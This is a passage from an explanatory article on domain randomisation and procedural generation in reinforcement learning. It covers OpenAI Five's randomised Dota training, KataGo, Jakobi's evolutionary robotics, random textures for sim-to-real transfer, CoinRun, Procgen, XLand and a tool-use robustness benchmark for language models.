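Heroes and items differ from the other randomised elements because opponents vary them. OpenAI Five's purchases followed a script, and in evaluation games it always bought the same items for each hero. Without randomisation, it would have trained only against opponents who bought from the same script. Randomising items therefore partly addresses uncertainty about what opponents will buy. However, a team with randomly altered items is usually weaker than one with a carefully planned set.

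The final agent could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which makes 6,188 possible teams of five. In small experiments, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, even though the tests used just five heroes and so favoured the smaller pool. By comparison, Dactyl needed over thirty times as much experience with full randomisation as without it. The slowdown from adding heroes may grow later in training, however. In April 2019, OpenAI reported that it had spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. It said the agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the new heroes, but wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level with them in time for its final match.

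OpenAI introduced lane assignments to deal with a local optimum. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight any opponent who came their way. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold from the other two lanes. A hero that left the group would probably have done worse at first, because it had never learned to play alone. OpenAI therefore assigned each hero to some of the lanes at random and, until a randomly chosen time in the game, subtracted 0.15 points of reward for every second it spent elsewhere. A hero that spent half a minute in the wrong lane lost 4.5 points, nearly as much as the 5 points for winning the game.

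### Learning to fight Roshan

Roshan stays in one place and waits for challengers. Early in training, OpenAI's agents had no chance against it and learned to stay away. They still avoided it once they were strong enough to win, so they didn't get the experience that would have shown them they could.

Randomising Roshan's health lets a team that is too weak to kill him at full health sometimes succeed. Suppose a team can remove a fraction h of his full health before all its heroes die. OpenAI's scheme gives each hero 5 points when the team picks up the Aegis, an item that Roshan drops, and deducts 1 point for dying. If Roshan always has full health, and we ignore all other rewards, every attack by a team with h below 1 earns each hero −1, so the policy learns to stay away.

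Now let Roshan's health be any fraction of its full value, all equally likely. The attack succeeds whenever that fraction is below h, which happens with probability h. A hero's average reward for attacking is then

$$5h-(1-h)=6h-1$$

This is positive when h is above one sixth. A team that can remove 30% of Roshan's full health earns 0.8 points per hero on average, compared with −1 before. The agent can do even better by attacking only when it can win, which is possible because OpenAI included Roshan's maximum health among the network's inputs. It then earns 5h per opportunity on average, which is positive even for the weakest team. Practice against a weak Roshan raises h, so the team can beat stronger ones and eventually the Roshan found in real matches.

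Random health therefore gives the agent a series of easier versions of the task, and nobody has to decide when it is ready for the next one. The calculation leaves out a lot, including the enemy team and the time the attack takes. OpenAI explained why it randomised health but did not report an experiment that trained the agent without this randomisation.

### Weighing the evidence

Lane assignment is the only randomisation that OpenAI's team tested by removing it. Agents trained without it did about as well as agents trained with it, and the team concluded that it might not have been necessary.

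We can't conclude much from that result about randomising health or speed, because a lane assignment changes the agent's reward and so falls outside domain randomization as Mehta's team defined it. OpenAI also tried randomising "team spirit", the degree to which heroes share their rewards, hoping to produce both selfish and selfless styles of play, but soon dropped it because it didn't seem to help. The two randomisations with clearly disappointing results therefore both changed the agent's goal rather than the characters or the monster.

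In its experiments, OpenAI usually measured skill by playing the agent against 83 reference agents, most of them past versions of OpenAI Five. If the lane experiment used the same measure, it could have missed an improvement against people who play in ways that those versions never did. Small improvements would also have been hard to detect, because identical training runs differed by about 2 points on OpenAI's skill scale, where a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games.

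OpenAI Five's matches against people are a better test of whether it could handle unfamiliar play. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to find out how exploitable it was.

In this event, called Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five. It won 99.4% of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before the main game had begun, and OpenAI counted these as wins. Without them, the agent won about 99.0% of 4,117 games. This lower figure probably understates its strength slightly, because people often quit when they were losing.

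Arena is good evidence that most people couldn't find a reliable way to beat the agent in four days. The agent lost 42 games to 29 teams, so at least one team won more than once, but the totals don't show whether the winning teams had found a trick or were just very strong. A longer event might have given players time to find and share more weaknesses.

The 99.4% win rate is much weaker evidence for randomisation. Nobody entered an otherwise identical agent trained without it, so we can't tell how much of the result came from randomisation and how much from the agent's enormous amount of practice or the rest of its design. OpenAI Five had also used randomisation in August 2018, when it lost both its games against professionals at that year's big tournament. OpenAI attributed the later victory over OG to eight times as much training computation.

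OpenAI Five could play alongside humans without extra training, even though it had always trained with copies of itself controlling all five heroes on a team. OpenAI had assumed that this would need dedicated training and was very surprised at how well it worked. Human testers said they felt supported by their artificial teammates. Randomisation may have helped the agent generalise to human teammates, since it had practised alongside heroes with odd attributes and items, but OpenAI didn't test this either.

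### Exploration or overspecialisation?

OpenAI mainly described its randomisations as a way to make the agent explore. They may also have helped by reducing its overspecialisation to the characters it kept meeting. Either effect could explain why an agent improves when its training becomes more varied, but insufficient exploration and overspecialisation are different problems.

An agent that explores poorly, for example by avoiding Roshan, never tries a better strategy, so it plays worse than it could even in the ordinary game against familiar opponents. An overspecialised agent may have little left to learn about beating its usual opponents, but it can lose to an unfamiliar opponent who gets a magic wand early.

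The first agent beat bots but not humans, which could mean that it was overspecialised or just that the humans were better players. Self-play also links the problems of exploration and overspecialisation. When one copy of the agent discovers a new strategy, the other faces an unfamiliar opponent, so better exploration by one copy can reduce overspecialisation in the other.

An experiment could separate them by changing when the randomisation happens. OpenAI, or anyone with a similar system, could train several agents under each of four conditions: no randomisation, randomisation throughout, randomisation only in the first half of training, and randomisation only in the second half. All would get the same amount of practice. Each agent would then play the ordinary game against familiar opponents, which had learned by self-play without randomisation, and unfamiliar ones, such as humans and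 scripted players with unusual strategies.

| Result to look for | If randomisation mainly improves exploration | If it mainly prevents overspecialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain against familiar opponents | Large | Small |
| Randomisation in the first half only | Most of the gain remains, because the agent has already found the better strategies | Much of the gain against unfamiliar opponents disappears as the agent specialises again |
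| Randomisation in the second half only | Helps less with strategies that the agent has already learned to avoid | Provides most of the gain against unfamiliar opponents |

Another useful experiment would replace randomisation with a different way of encouraging exploration. OpenAI Five already had an *entropy bonus*, a term in the training objective that favours less predictable actions. If randomisation helps only by encouraging exploration, a good enough alternative should produce the same improvement without altering the game.

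The reason for randomising may differ between parameters. Randomising Roshan's health is most naturally seen as a way to help exploration, while random items seem more likely to prevent overspecialisation. A full-sized version of the experiment would be very expensive, since even OpenAI's faster second training run took two months. But the team's smaller experiments took about a week each, and researchers can make similar comparisons more cheaply in simple games by keeping some levels out of training and using them for the test.

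### KataGo and the game of Go

The board game Go is another case in which the simulator is exact. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 points, and score the points they occupy or surround. The second player receives extra points, called *komi*, to make up for moving second. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, a program that learned the game entirely by self-play. Most similar programs could play only one board size under one set of rules, but KataGo's training varied both:

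- **Board size.** At first 37.5% of games used the full 19 by 19 board, rising to 50% after two days. The rest used boards from 9 by 9 to 18 by 18, with larger ones more common.
- **Rules.** The program chose at random between two versions of the rule against repeating a position, and between allowing and forbidding moves that capture the player's own stones.
- **Komi.** The usual value is 7.5. KataGo drew it from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, but in 5% of games it used a standard deviation of 10, which sometimes gave one side a huge advantage.
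- **Handicaps and openings.** In 5% of games, the first player could receive free extra moves. Games also began with some moves chosen partly at random, about 14 on average on the full board, and another 5% contained a deliberately strange opening.

Wu's purpose differed from OpenAI's. He thought that these variations, beyond the minimum randomness that self-play needs, had very little effect on how quickly KataGo learned or how strong it became. He included them mainly so that amateurs could use KataGo to analyse their own games. Amateurs play on small boards, give each other handicaps and make mistakes that expert programs would never make. If a program trained only on its own best play, it could become superb at Go, but its training would not include the positions its users want to understand.

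Many of KataGo's variations are situations that its users will encounter, unlike a Dota match with a weakened Roshan. The strange openings are closer to OpenAI's randomised heroes, because they force the program into positions it would otherwise not reach in self-play.

KataGo's results suggest that this breadth needn't prevent an agent from becoming very strong at the standard game. On a full board with a komi of 7.5, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a leading program from Facebook, after training with about a fiftieth as much computation. At least half of its training games after the first two days were on the full board, and the others evidently did no serious harm to its play there.

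Wu also ran ablations of six parts of the system, but none removed the varied boards, rules or komi. One removed playout cap randomization, but that technique varies how long the program searches before each move, not the game itself. His view that the variations had little effect on strength is therefore an informed but untested judgement. KataGo's other improvements could have hidden a moderate loss or gain in strength from the variations.

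*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that KataGo's developers later randomised more of the rules, including the scoring method. Opponents trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses could still beat it.

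## Can one randomisation serve both purposes?

OpenAI varied a robot's fingertip friction in simulation because it couldn't measure the real value. It varied a Dota hero's starting health, which it knew exactly, to prevent overspecialisation. Other cases are harder to classify, including some of the earliest work on domain randomization, and in several of them a single random draw serves both purposes.

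### Minimal simulations

In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics used artificial evolution to design robot controllers. They scored a population of neural networks on a task, bred new ones from the better networks by mixing and mutating them, and repeated this for hundreds or thousands of generations. Scoring every network on a real robot would have been far too slow. Critics doubted that simulation could replace the real robot, since a simulator accurate enough for a complicated robot might be slow to run and very hard to build. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a crude simulator would do if its designer randomised it in the right way.

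Every simulation leaves most of the world out and gets the rest slightly wrong. Jakobi therefore asked designers to begin by choosing a *base set*, a short list of real interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are sufficient for the task. One example is the way the wheels respond to the motors. Everything in the simulation that doesn't model the base set is an *implementation aspect*, a detail that the program needs in order to run but that has no basis in reality. He recommended randomising both, for different reasons:

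- **Parts that model the base set** should vary slightly, by roughly as much as the designer thinks the model is wrong. A controller then has to tolerate errors in them to score well.
- **Implementation aspects** should vary so much that the only practicable strategy is to ignore them.

His *radical envelope of noise hypothesis* is that a controller which reliably scores well under both kinds of variation will also work on the real robot, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. But evolution may fail to find such a controller if the variation is too great.

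Suppose a real light sensor, pointed at a dark wall, always returns a number between 0 and 13. The interval is a fact about the world, so it can belong to the base set. The programmer chooses whether the simulated readings jump around within the interval or stay at 7, so this behaviour is an implementation aspect and should change from trial to trial.

It is essential to change the randomisation *between* trials. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi's group had added more noise to every trial than the real robot experienced. The controllers evolved to use the extra noise and failed on the robot. A controller can rely on noise that is always present, as it can on any other constant feature of the simulation. This supports drawing parameters once per episode, a practice that Muratore's review describes as a convention without a rigorous justification.

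### A maze without a junction

Jakobi tried the method on a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. The robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a lamp on its left or right, and turn to the same side when it reached a T-junction. His simulator was about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the corridor, the program turned it through 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second corridor.

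This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. To stop controllers from using that wall, the program made the sensors give high readings for it in some trials, low readings in others and random readings in the rest. It also varied the base set a little, for example by making the robot drift to one side by a different amount in each trial.

Evolution took about four hours on a workstation of the time. The resulting network turned the correct way in all 60 trials on the real robot. Twenty of those trials took place in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, outside the randomised range of 13 to 23 centimetres used in simulation. Perhaps the controller still worked there because it steered by its distance from the walls.

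In a second experiment, a camera-carrying robot suspended from a frame had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square while lamps above it flashed at different rates. Controllers that earlier researchers had evolved directly on the robot were about 80% reliable under steady lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulator specified only that walls looked dark and the two shapes looked bright, and it varied the way each pixel's brightness changed within those limits. His controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials.

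These are impressive results for such simple simulators, but neither experiment included controllers evolved without the variation. The comparison with the earlier triangle experiment is also imperfect, because Jakobi had to switch to a different kind of neural network after the original kind failed to learn to cope with his randomised simulator.

### Comparing Jakobi's division with the two uses

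Varying the base set slightly is a clear example of using randomisation to cope with uncertain simulator parameters, because the random drift represents a belief about how wrong the wheel model might be.

Varying the implementation aspects is more like the generality use, because it prevents overspecialisation to features of training that the task doesn't require, such as the solid wall behind the robot. But Jakobi wanted his robot to ignore the wall, whereas OpenAI wanted its Dota agent to adjust its play to a hero's health. The imaginary wall also has no true value, unlike a hero's health. And Jakobi's robot had to succeed in a real maze, which is the kind of test that matters in the uncertainty use.

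Jakobi's own list of implementation aspects shows how hard the distinction is to make. It includes the width of the corridor and the side the lamp was on. Real corridors do have a width, and the robot has to use the lamp to choose which way to turn. Jakobi wanted to rule out controllers that relied on one particular value, for instance by always turning left.

Randomising the corridor's width, for example, serves both purposes. A designer who hasn't seen the real maze doesn't know how wide its corridors will be, and may also want a robot that can handle many mazes, so the same line of code covers both needs.

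### Training in rooms that look like nothing on Earth

The random textures in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* are also hard to assign to just one of the two uses. Tobin, Fong and colleagues hoped that, with enough variety in training, the network would treat a real room as one more variation.

They trained a separate network for each of eight simple shapes, such as a cone or a cube, to estimate the object's position from one camera image. Each network could learn its object's size and shape but not its colour, which changed in every image. They took 480 photographs of a real table from about a metre away, without controlling the lighting or tidying the cables on the floor. The networks' average error was about 1.5 centimetres on these photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up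 the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, including from cluttered scenes with other objects of the same colour.

Tobin and colleagues also tested which kinds of variety mattered. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell considerably when the images shared fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. Leaving stray objects out of the training images raised the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, so random textures alone evidently didn't teach the network to ignore such objects.

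### How random textures make colour useless

Suppose a network has to find a cube on a table, and call the cube's true position along the table *y*. The network has two clues. One is the position of the reddest patch in the image, *c*. The other is an estimate based on shape, *s*, which is right on average but typically off by a distance τ. The network's answer is a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat{y}=w\,c+(1-w)\,s$$

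In an ordinary simulator, the cube might be the only red thing in the scene. The red patch then gives the cube's position exactly, so *c* = *y* and the mean squared error is (1 − w)²τ². This is zero when w = 1, so training makes the network rely on the red patch and ignore shape.

Now let the program repaint everything at random for each image. The reddest patch may be on the wall or on another object, and its position is unrelated to the cube's. If both positions have the same average and the same standard deviation σ, the mean squared error becomes

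$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{y}-y)^2\right]=2w^2\sigma^2+(1-w)^2\tau^2$$

and the best weight on colour is

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

If σ is 20 centimetres and τ is 1 centimetre, this is 1/801, or about 0.1%. On a real table with a blue cube and a red mug, the network that learned to look for red would typically miss by about 28 centimetres, compared with about 1 centimetre for the network trained on random colours.

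Real networks combine far more clues than this, and in more complicated ways, but training affects them similarly. A clue that is useless on average across the training images can only add error, so training reduces the network's reliance on it. The network's answer then stays the same when the colours change, which researchers call *invariance*.

Training on random colours doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to ignore colour, because it may memorise the scenes it trained on. In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target in front of randomly coloured tables and backgrounds. The policy overfitted to the colours it had seen, did badly in simulated scenes with new ones, and touched the target in 5 of 10 trials on a real arm. They then added a term to the training objective that pushed the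 network to treat two images alike if they led to the same rewards and the same kind of future. The new policy succeeded in 8 of 10 real trials, and a variant of it in 7. Ten trials are too few to show that the difference between 8 and 5 isn't chance, but the new policy also did better in simulation, averaged over ten training runs.

Mozifian and colleagues treat randomising colours as a series of experiments that reveal which features of a scene affect the task. They conclude that the random values needn't be realistic, as long as the randomisation covers whatever varies in the real world. They extend this to physics, suggesting that even an extreme friction coefficient could be useful. Their main theorem about which changes are safe doesn't support this extension, because it covers only changes that leave the physics and the reward unchanged, such as repainting a table.

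Invariance to colour is useful only if the task doesn't depend on colour. *Adversarial Domain Randomization* (Khirodkar and Kitani, 2018) gives the example of a network that finds cars in photographs. Its designers can paint the simulated cars any colour, because colour doesn't affect whether something is a car. If the task is to find *red* cars, the same randomisation would destroy information the network needs. Designers therefore have to know what the task depends on, even if they know nothing about how the real scene will look.

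### Flying a drone down a corridor

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) used random textures to train a policy instead of an object detector. The policy steered a small drone along corridors using a single camera. They trained it entirely in simulated corridors with random lighting, furniture and wall textures. These corridors were less strange than the scenes in Tobin's experiment. Sadeghi and Levine describe some of their textures as realistic and some as not, while Tobin and colleagues say that most of the roughly 200 textures in *CAD2RL* were realistic.

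They flew the drone in two real buildings and compared its controller with a simpler one that only checked for a metre of clear space ahead.

| Building | Average distance between collisions, full method | Simpler controller |
|---|---|---|
| Corridors about 3 metres wide | 27.3 m | 12.5 m |
| Corridors about 2 metres wide, with glossy walls | 13.7 m | 7.6 m |

The drone flew a reasonable distance without having trained on any real images, but it still crashed fairly often. In a separate flight, it hit a glass door that reflected the corridor behind it, a situation unlike anything in its training. The table is based on only 30 collisions in total. It also doesn't measure the benefit of random textures, since the simpler controller seems to have trained on the same kind of images.

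Sadeghi and Levine tested the textures separately. They trained networks to mark the free space in an image and tested them on 620 real images, with correct answers from a depth camera. A network trained with random textures and lighting did better than one trained in the same nine simulated corridors with fixed textures and lighting. This is good evidence that varying appearance helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of the textures from that of the lighting.

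They gave two explanations for why domain randomization helps. One is coverage, since more varied simulated scenes are more likely to include some that share the real world's properties. The other is invariance, since a network that can't rely on surface appearance has to learn about the shape of the space. A decade later, Park and Lee (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the method in both ways.

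The two explanations, coverage and invariance, correspond roughly to the two uses. Coverage deals with uncertainty about how the real room looks, and invariance prevents overspecialisation to the simulated room's appearance. They also support each other. If a network has learned to ignore colour, the real room's colours needn't lie inside the randomised range, so coverage matters only for the features the network still uses.

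### Would knowing the true value end the need?

Asking what a designer would do if told a parameter's true value before training can help to identify why they randomised it. A designer who would fix the parameter at that value was randomising to deal with uncertainty, while one who would keep the whole range was doing so for generality. A designer who would narrow the range but not remove it probably had both reasons, or doubts the rest of the simulator.

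| Parameter | Would knowing its true value end the need to randomise it? |
|---|---|
| Friction on a robot | Mostly |
| Texture of a real table | Only partly |
| Starting health of a Dota hero | No |
| Items bought by a Dota opponent | For one known opponent, largely; for opponents in general, no |

In the puck example, an engineer who knew the friction exactly would have no reason to train on a range of values. But Xu and Tran's swing-up controller for a real cart needed a little randomisation even though they knew the cart's physical values well. Good measurements are therefore a reason to narrow the range, but not always to remove it.

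**Texture.** One of Sadeghi and Levine's comparisons comes close to carrying out the thought experiment. They trained another free-space network on a detailed scan of a real corridor, including its shape and textures. The corridor was in one of the two buildings where they had taken the test images. This network did substantially worse than the one trained on random textures, so knowing what a real corridor looked like hadn't removed the need for variety. However, the test images came from five corridors with different lighting, so the scan didn't show what all of them looked like. It also offered less variety in shape than the nine simulated corridors.

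Realism can still help. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) trained networks to locate a cube and tested them on 250 real images. Textures from the ambientCG library worked much better than computer-generated patterns. The paper suggests that this was because the library's textures were of higher quality and more varied, so the result doesn't show how much realism contributed on its own. A designer who knew the true texture of a table would probably want to include it among the random ones, but would have little reason to train on it alone unless the robot would only ever work at that table in the same light.

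Randomising starting health clearly does not serve both purposes, because OpenAI knew the value from the beginning, so there was no uncertainty to cope with. The same is true of Roshan's health.

If OpenAI had known exactly which items one human team would buy in one match, it could have trained against them, as it did with Pajkatt's early magic wand. It would then have had much less reason to randomise opponents' items.

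But the next opponent may buy something else, so there is no single true value for OpenAI to learn. At most, it could find out how often people buy each item. It would still draw the items at random, but from a more accurate distribution. Opponents can also respond to the agent, unlike a table or a fingertip. If people discovered that the agent had trained only against common purchases, they would have a reason to try uncommon ones.

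## How much variety does it take to stop an agent overspecialising?

OpenAI could not say how much randomised training had helped its Dota agents, because it never compared their performance on variations they had trained on with their performance on new ones. Other researchers have made this comparison in simpler games, where they can count the variations and hold some out for testing.

Suppose a policy trains on n fixed worlds, ξ₁ to ξₙ, drawn from p(ξ), and then faces new draws from the same distribution. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between its two average scores:

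$$G(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\xi_i)-\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]$$

The sum gives the policy's average return in the worlds where it trained. The term after the minus sign is the domain randomization objective, which is the policy's average return over worlds drawn from p(ξ). A policy that has memorised its training worlds has a large gap between the two. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a policy works, and neither does a small performance gap on a robot.

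The gap also doesn't measure performance in worlds that p(ξ) cannot produce. An agent could master every level a program can build and still fail on one that a person designed by hand. The early experiments tested only new draws from a generator, so they don't show whether variety also improves results outside it.

### Building levels with a program

In *procedural generation*, a program builds each level of a game from a random seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. Researchers can therefore train an agent on 500 seeds, test it on others, and know exactly how many levels it saw in training.

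The seed takes the place of ξ in the training loop, but nearby seeds don't necessarily give similar environments. A table with a friction coefficient of 0.21 is much like one at 0.20, so practice on one helps with the other, but seeds 20 and 21 may give levels with nothing obvious in common. A generator can also change a level's structure, such as the number of platforms or the route through a maze, whereas varying a few numerical parameters does not.

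These structural choices multiply quickly. If a level has ten sections and each can be one of five types, there are nearly 10 million (5¹⁰) possible levels. An agent can practise only a tiny fraction of them, so to do well on the rest it has to learn how to handle the sections rather than memorise whole levels. The drawback for the designer is that the range no longer has endpoints to read off, because it consists of whatever the program can build.

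### Counting levels in CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to measure the gap. The agent's character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. It dies if it touches an obstacle, and it earns a reward only for reaching the coin. The coin is always at the right end, so the agent can rely on its position without penalty. The generator picks one of three difficulty settings for each level, which affects the number, length and height of its sections and how often obstacles appear.

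The team trained eight agents, each on a set of between 100 and 16,000 levels. A ninth got a new random level in every episode and played about 2 million. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so those with fewer levels repeated each one more often. The team ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time, and compared two neural networks: a small one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved.

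| Training levels | Small network, seen levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, seen levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

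Even in such a simple game, agents that had practised on 100 levels failed a third of new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels to bring the gap in performance between practised and new levels below 2 percentage points. With that many levels, the small network still had a gap of nearly 12 points.

After practising on 2,000 levels, the deeper network solved about as many new levels as the small one did with unlimited practice levels. As the number of practice levels rose from 100 to 16,000, the small network's score on unseen levels rose by 21 points, but its score on seen levels fell by 10. About a third of the narrowing of the gap between the two scores came from the agent getting worse at the levels it had practised. With the deeper network, nearly all of the narrowing came from better results on new levels.

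The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a second game, the agent had to find its way through mazes up to 25 squares across while seeing only the 9 by 9 patch around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones. Closing the gap took between 64,000 and 128,000 mazes.

There are also ways to reduce overspecialisation without adding levels. With the training set fixed at 500 levels, the team tried covering parts of each image with randomly coloured rectangles, which they compare to domain randomization in robotics. This helped on new levels, as did several standard techniques for preventing overfitting. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped more, as did increasing the entropy bonus, which OpenAI Five also used. Both changes made the agent's behaviour less predictable, so an agent can evidently get some variety from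 a few levels by leaving its usual path through them.

### Sixteen games

CoinRun might have been an unusual game, so *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes a revised CoinRun. In other games, agents dig for diamonds, cross busy roads, steal a gem from behind coloured locks or eat smaller fish. The generator controls different things in different games. In most it builds the layout or decides where and when things appear, but in one it also sets the health of an enemy boss, much as OpenAI did with Roshan.

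The team trained agents for 200 million time steps each on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted to small training sets. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones.

Another experiment imitated the way researchers usually trained agents on old Atari games, where every attempt starts from nearly the same situation. The levels came in a fixed order, and the agent moved to the next level if it succeeded and went back to the first if it failed. In most of the games, agents became competent at the first several levels. But testing the same agents on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

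Cobbe and colleagues also found that, in many games, adding levels beyond a certain number raised the agents' scores on the *training* levels. This is odd if agents are memorising the levels, since they have more to memorise. The researchers attribute it to easy levels, which teach agents skills that help with harder ones. In each of eight games, they also trained an agent on a single hard level. These agents scored zero after 200 million time steps, because random behaviour almost never reached the reward.

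In these games, variety seems to have both improved exploration and reduced overspecialisation, the two possible explanations for why randomisation helped OpenAI's Dota agents. Higher scores on the training levels suggest better exploration, by the same mechanism as the weakened Roshan, and the smaller gap indicates less overspecialisation.

The training and test levels in CoinRun and Procgen differed only in their seeds, so these experiments are strong evidence about how agents handle new levels from the same generator, but they did not test anything outside it. The networks were also small by current standards and learned each game from scratch. A large model already trained on other data may need far fewer variations, or different ones.

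### New games in XLand

Every CoinRun level sets the same task. In 2021, a team at DeepMind varied the task as well. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world where players move between floors and handle coloured objects. A program varied three things:

- **The world:** the layout of floors and ramps, the lighting, and where objects and players start.
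- **The game:** a goal for each player, built from relations such as being near, on, seeing or holding something. An example is to hold a purple sphere while being near a yellow one.
- **The other players:** trained agents of different abilities, with goals of their own.

The controls, the physics and the types of building block stayed the same. Each agent received its own goal as an input, but not the other players' goals. Changing the goal changes the reward function, which goes beyond domain randomization as Mehta's team defined it.

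One of the trained agents had practised on 700,000 games. For the main test, the team generated 1,678 combinations of world and game and combined each with seven different co-players, making 11,746 tasks. They had kept these games and worlds, and any too similar to them, out of training. The final agent earned at least some reward in 95% of the tasks. The team examined the remaining tasks and concluded that they were impossible even for a person, for example because the agent had to make an opponent hold something.

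Earning some reward is a weak test, since a single rewarded moment in a two-minute episode is enough. The agent also did well on a stricter test, with a median score 12% above a reference level that the team estimated for each game from the best mixture of trained agents it had.

The main test used essentially the same generator as training, so it measured performance on new tasks from that generator, although most of the co-players were also new. To test beyond this, the team designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Some were rare in training, and others were impossible for the training generator to produce. The team also changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training.

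| Unfamiliar situation | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| The goal changes partway through the episode | Scored almost as well as when starting afresh with the new goal |
| An object is on a higher floor with no ramp | In one example, threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze it in place and walked up it |
| Reaching the object requires several ramps | Failed |
| A chasm with no way out lies between the agent and the object | Fell in and stayed there |
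| The agent has to lead a player who follows it onto a particular floor | Failed, and didn't experiment to find out how the other player behaved |

The layouts of the training worlds varied, but none contained a place the agents couldn't escape, so falling was never a serious mistake. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assumed they could not get trapped.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity in the Alignment Newsletter, explained this failure with a simple rule that a model will cope with changes in a feature if, and only if, that feature varied a lot in training. The cube-finding network that relied on red fits the rule because the cube's colour never varied in training. Shah described the rule as only a first approximation. The agent that made its own ramp is a counterexample, or at least a sign that behaviour learned for other purposes sometimes carries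 over.

Shah also predicted that the agents would fail in almost any environment other than XLand, and rejected the idea that they had learned general strategies for solving problems. DeepMind's tests all took place inside XLand, so they can't settle this. The tests also don't show how many games the agents needed, because the team's ablations removed parts of the training method rather than reducing the number of games.

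The agent at first failed the task with the player that follows it, but after 30 more minutes of training on an easy version, it learned to lead that player to the right floor. An agent that started from scratch learned nothing useful from the same amount of practice on most of the hand-designed tasks the team tried. Varied training can therefore help an agent learn a new task even when it isn't enough to solve the task immediately.

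### Language models and unreliable tools

Language models are trained on a vast amount of varied text before reinforcement learning begins, so we might expect them to be harder to overspecialise. *AgentRobustBench* tests models on 199 tasks in which they must call the right software tool with the right arguments. It then alters these tasks in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure.

The same paper trains a model on altered tasks. An existing recipe uses reinforcement learning to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on 4,000 clean examples. The paper replaces these with 3,984 altered examples and leaves the training code unchanged. The altered examples are divided equally among 16 of the 22 types of alteration. The other six types, in which a tool returns an error after the model's first call, appear only in the test. The accuracies below are calculated from the clean scores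 and the drops that the paper reports.

| Test condition | Types | Included in altered training? | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after altered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | – | No | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Typos and rewording in the request or the tool descriptions | 4 | Yes | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Extra tools, such as one with the same name but the wrong parameters | 6 | Yes | 49.5% | 49.6% |
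| Misleading names and descriptions, such as a wrong tool labelled "Fast" | 6 | Yes | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Errors after the first call, such as a timeout | 6 | No | 32.3% | 41.2% |

The 199 test tasks are separate from the training examples, so for the 16 types used in training, they test the agent on new examples. Varying a feature in training doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to cope with it. Practice with misleading descriptions helped a lot, but practice with extra tools made no difference, which the paper suggests was due to the model's limited capacity rather than the training data.

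The last row of the table shows performance outside the generator. The model had never seen a tool fail during its reinforcement learning, but it coped with failures better after practising on other kinds of trouble. It failed 702 of 1,194 tests with errors, down from 808. The main change was that it gave up less often: it replied without trying another call about 240 times, down from 380, while wrong calls rose slightly. The paper concludes that practice on difficult inputs made the model more persistent.

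Part of this gain may come from avoiding harm caused by clean training. The original model handled errors correctly about 37% of the time. Clean training lowered this to 32%, and altered training raised it to 41%, so the drop under clean training accounts for about half the difference between the two trained models. The drop looks like overspecialisation, though 5 points could partly be chance.

A further experiment more directly compares training with and without the alteration being tested. After training only on reworded text and extra tools, the model's accuracy on misleading descriptions rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When a training set of the same size also included misleading descriptions, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training without misleading descriptions therefore produced a little over a third of the gain from training that included them. The paper's error margins account for the choice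 of test tasks but not for variation between training runs, and the results come from only one small model.

### Altered tests for robot policies

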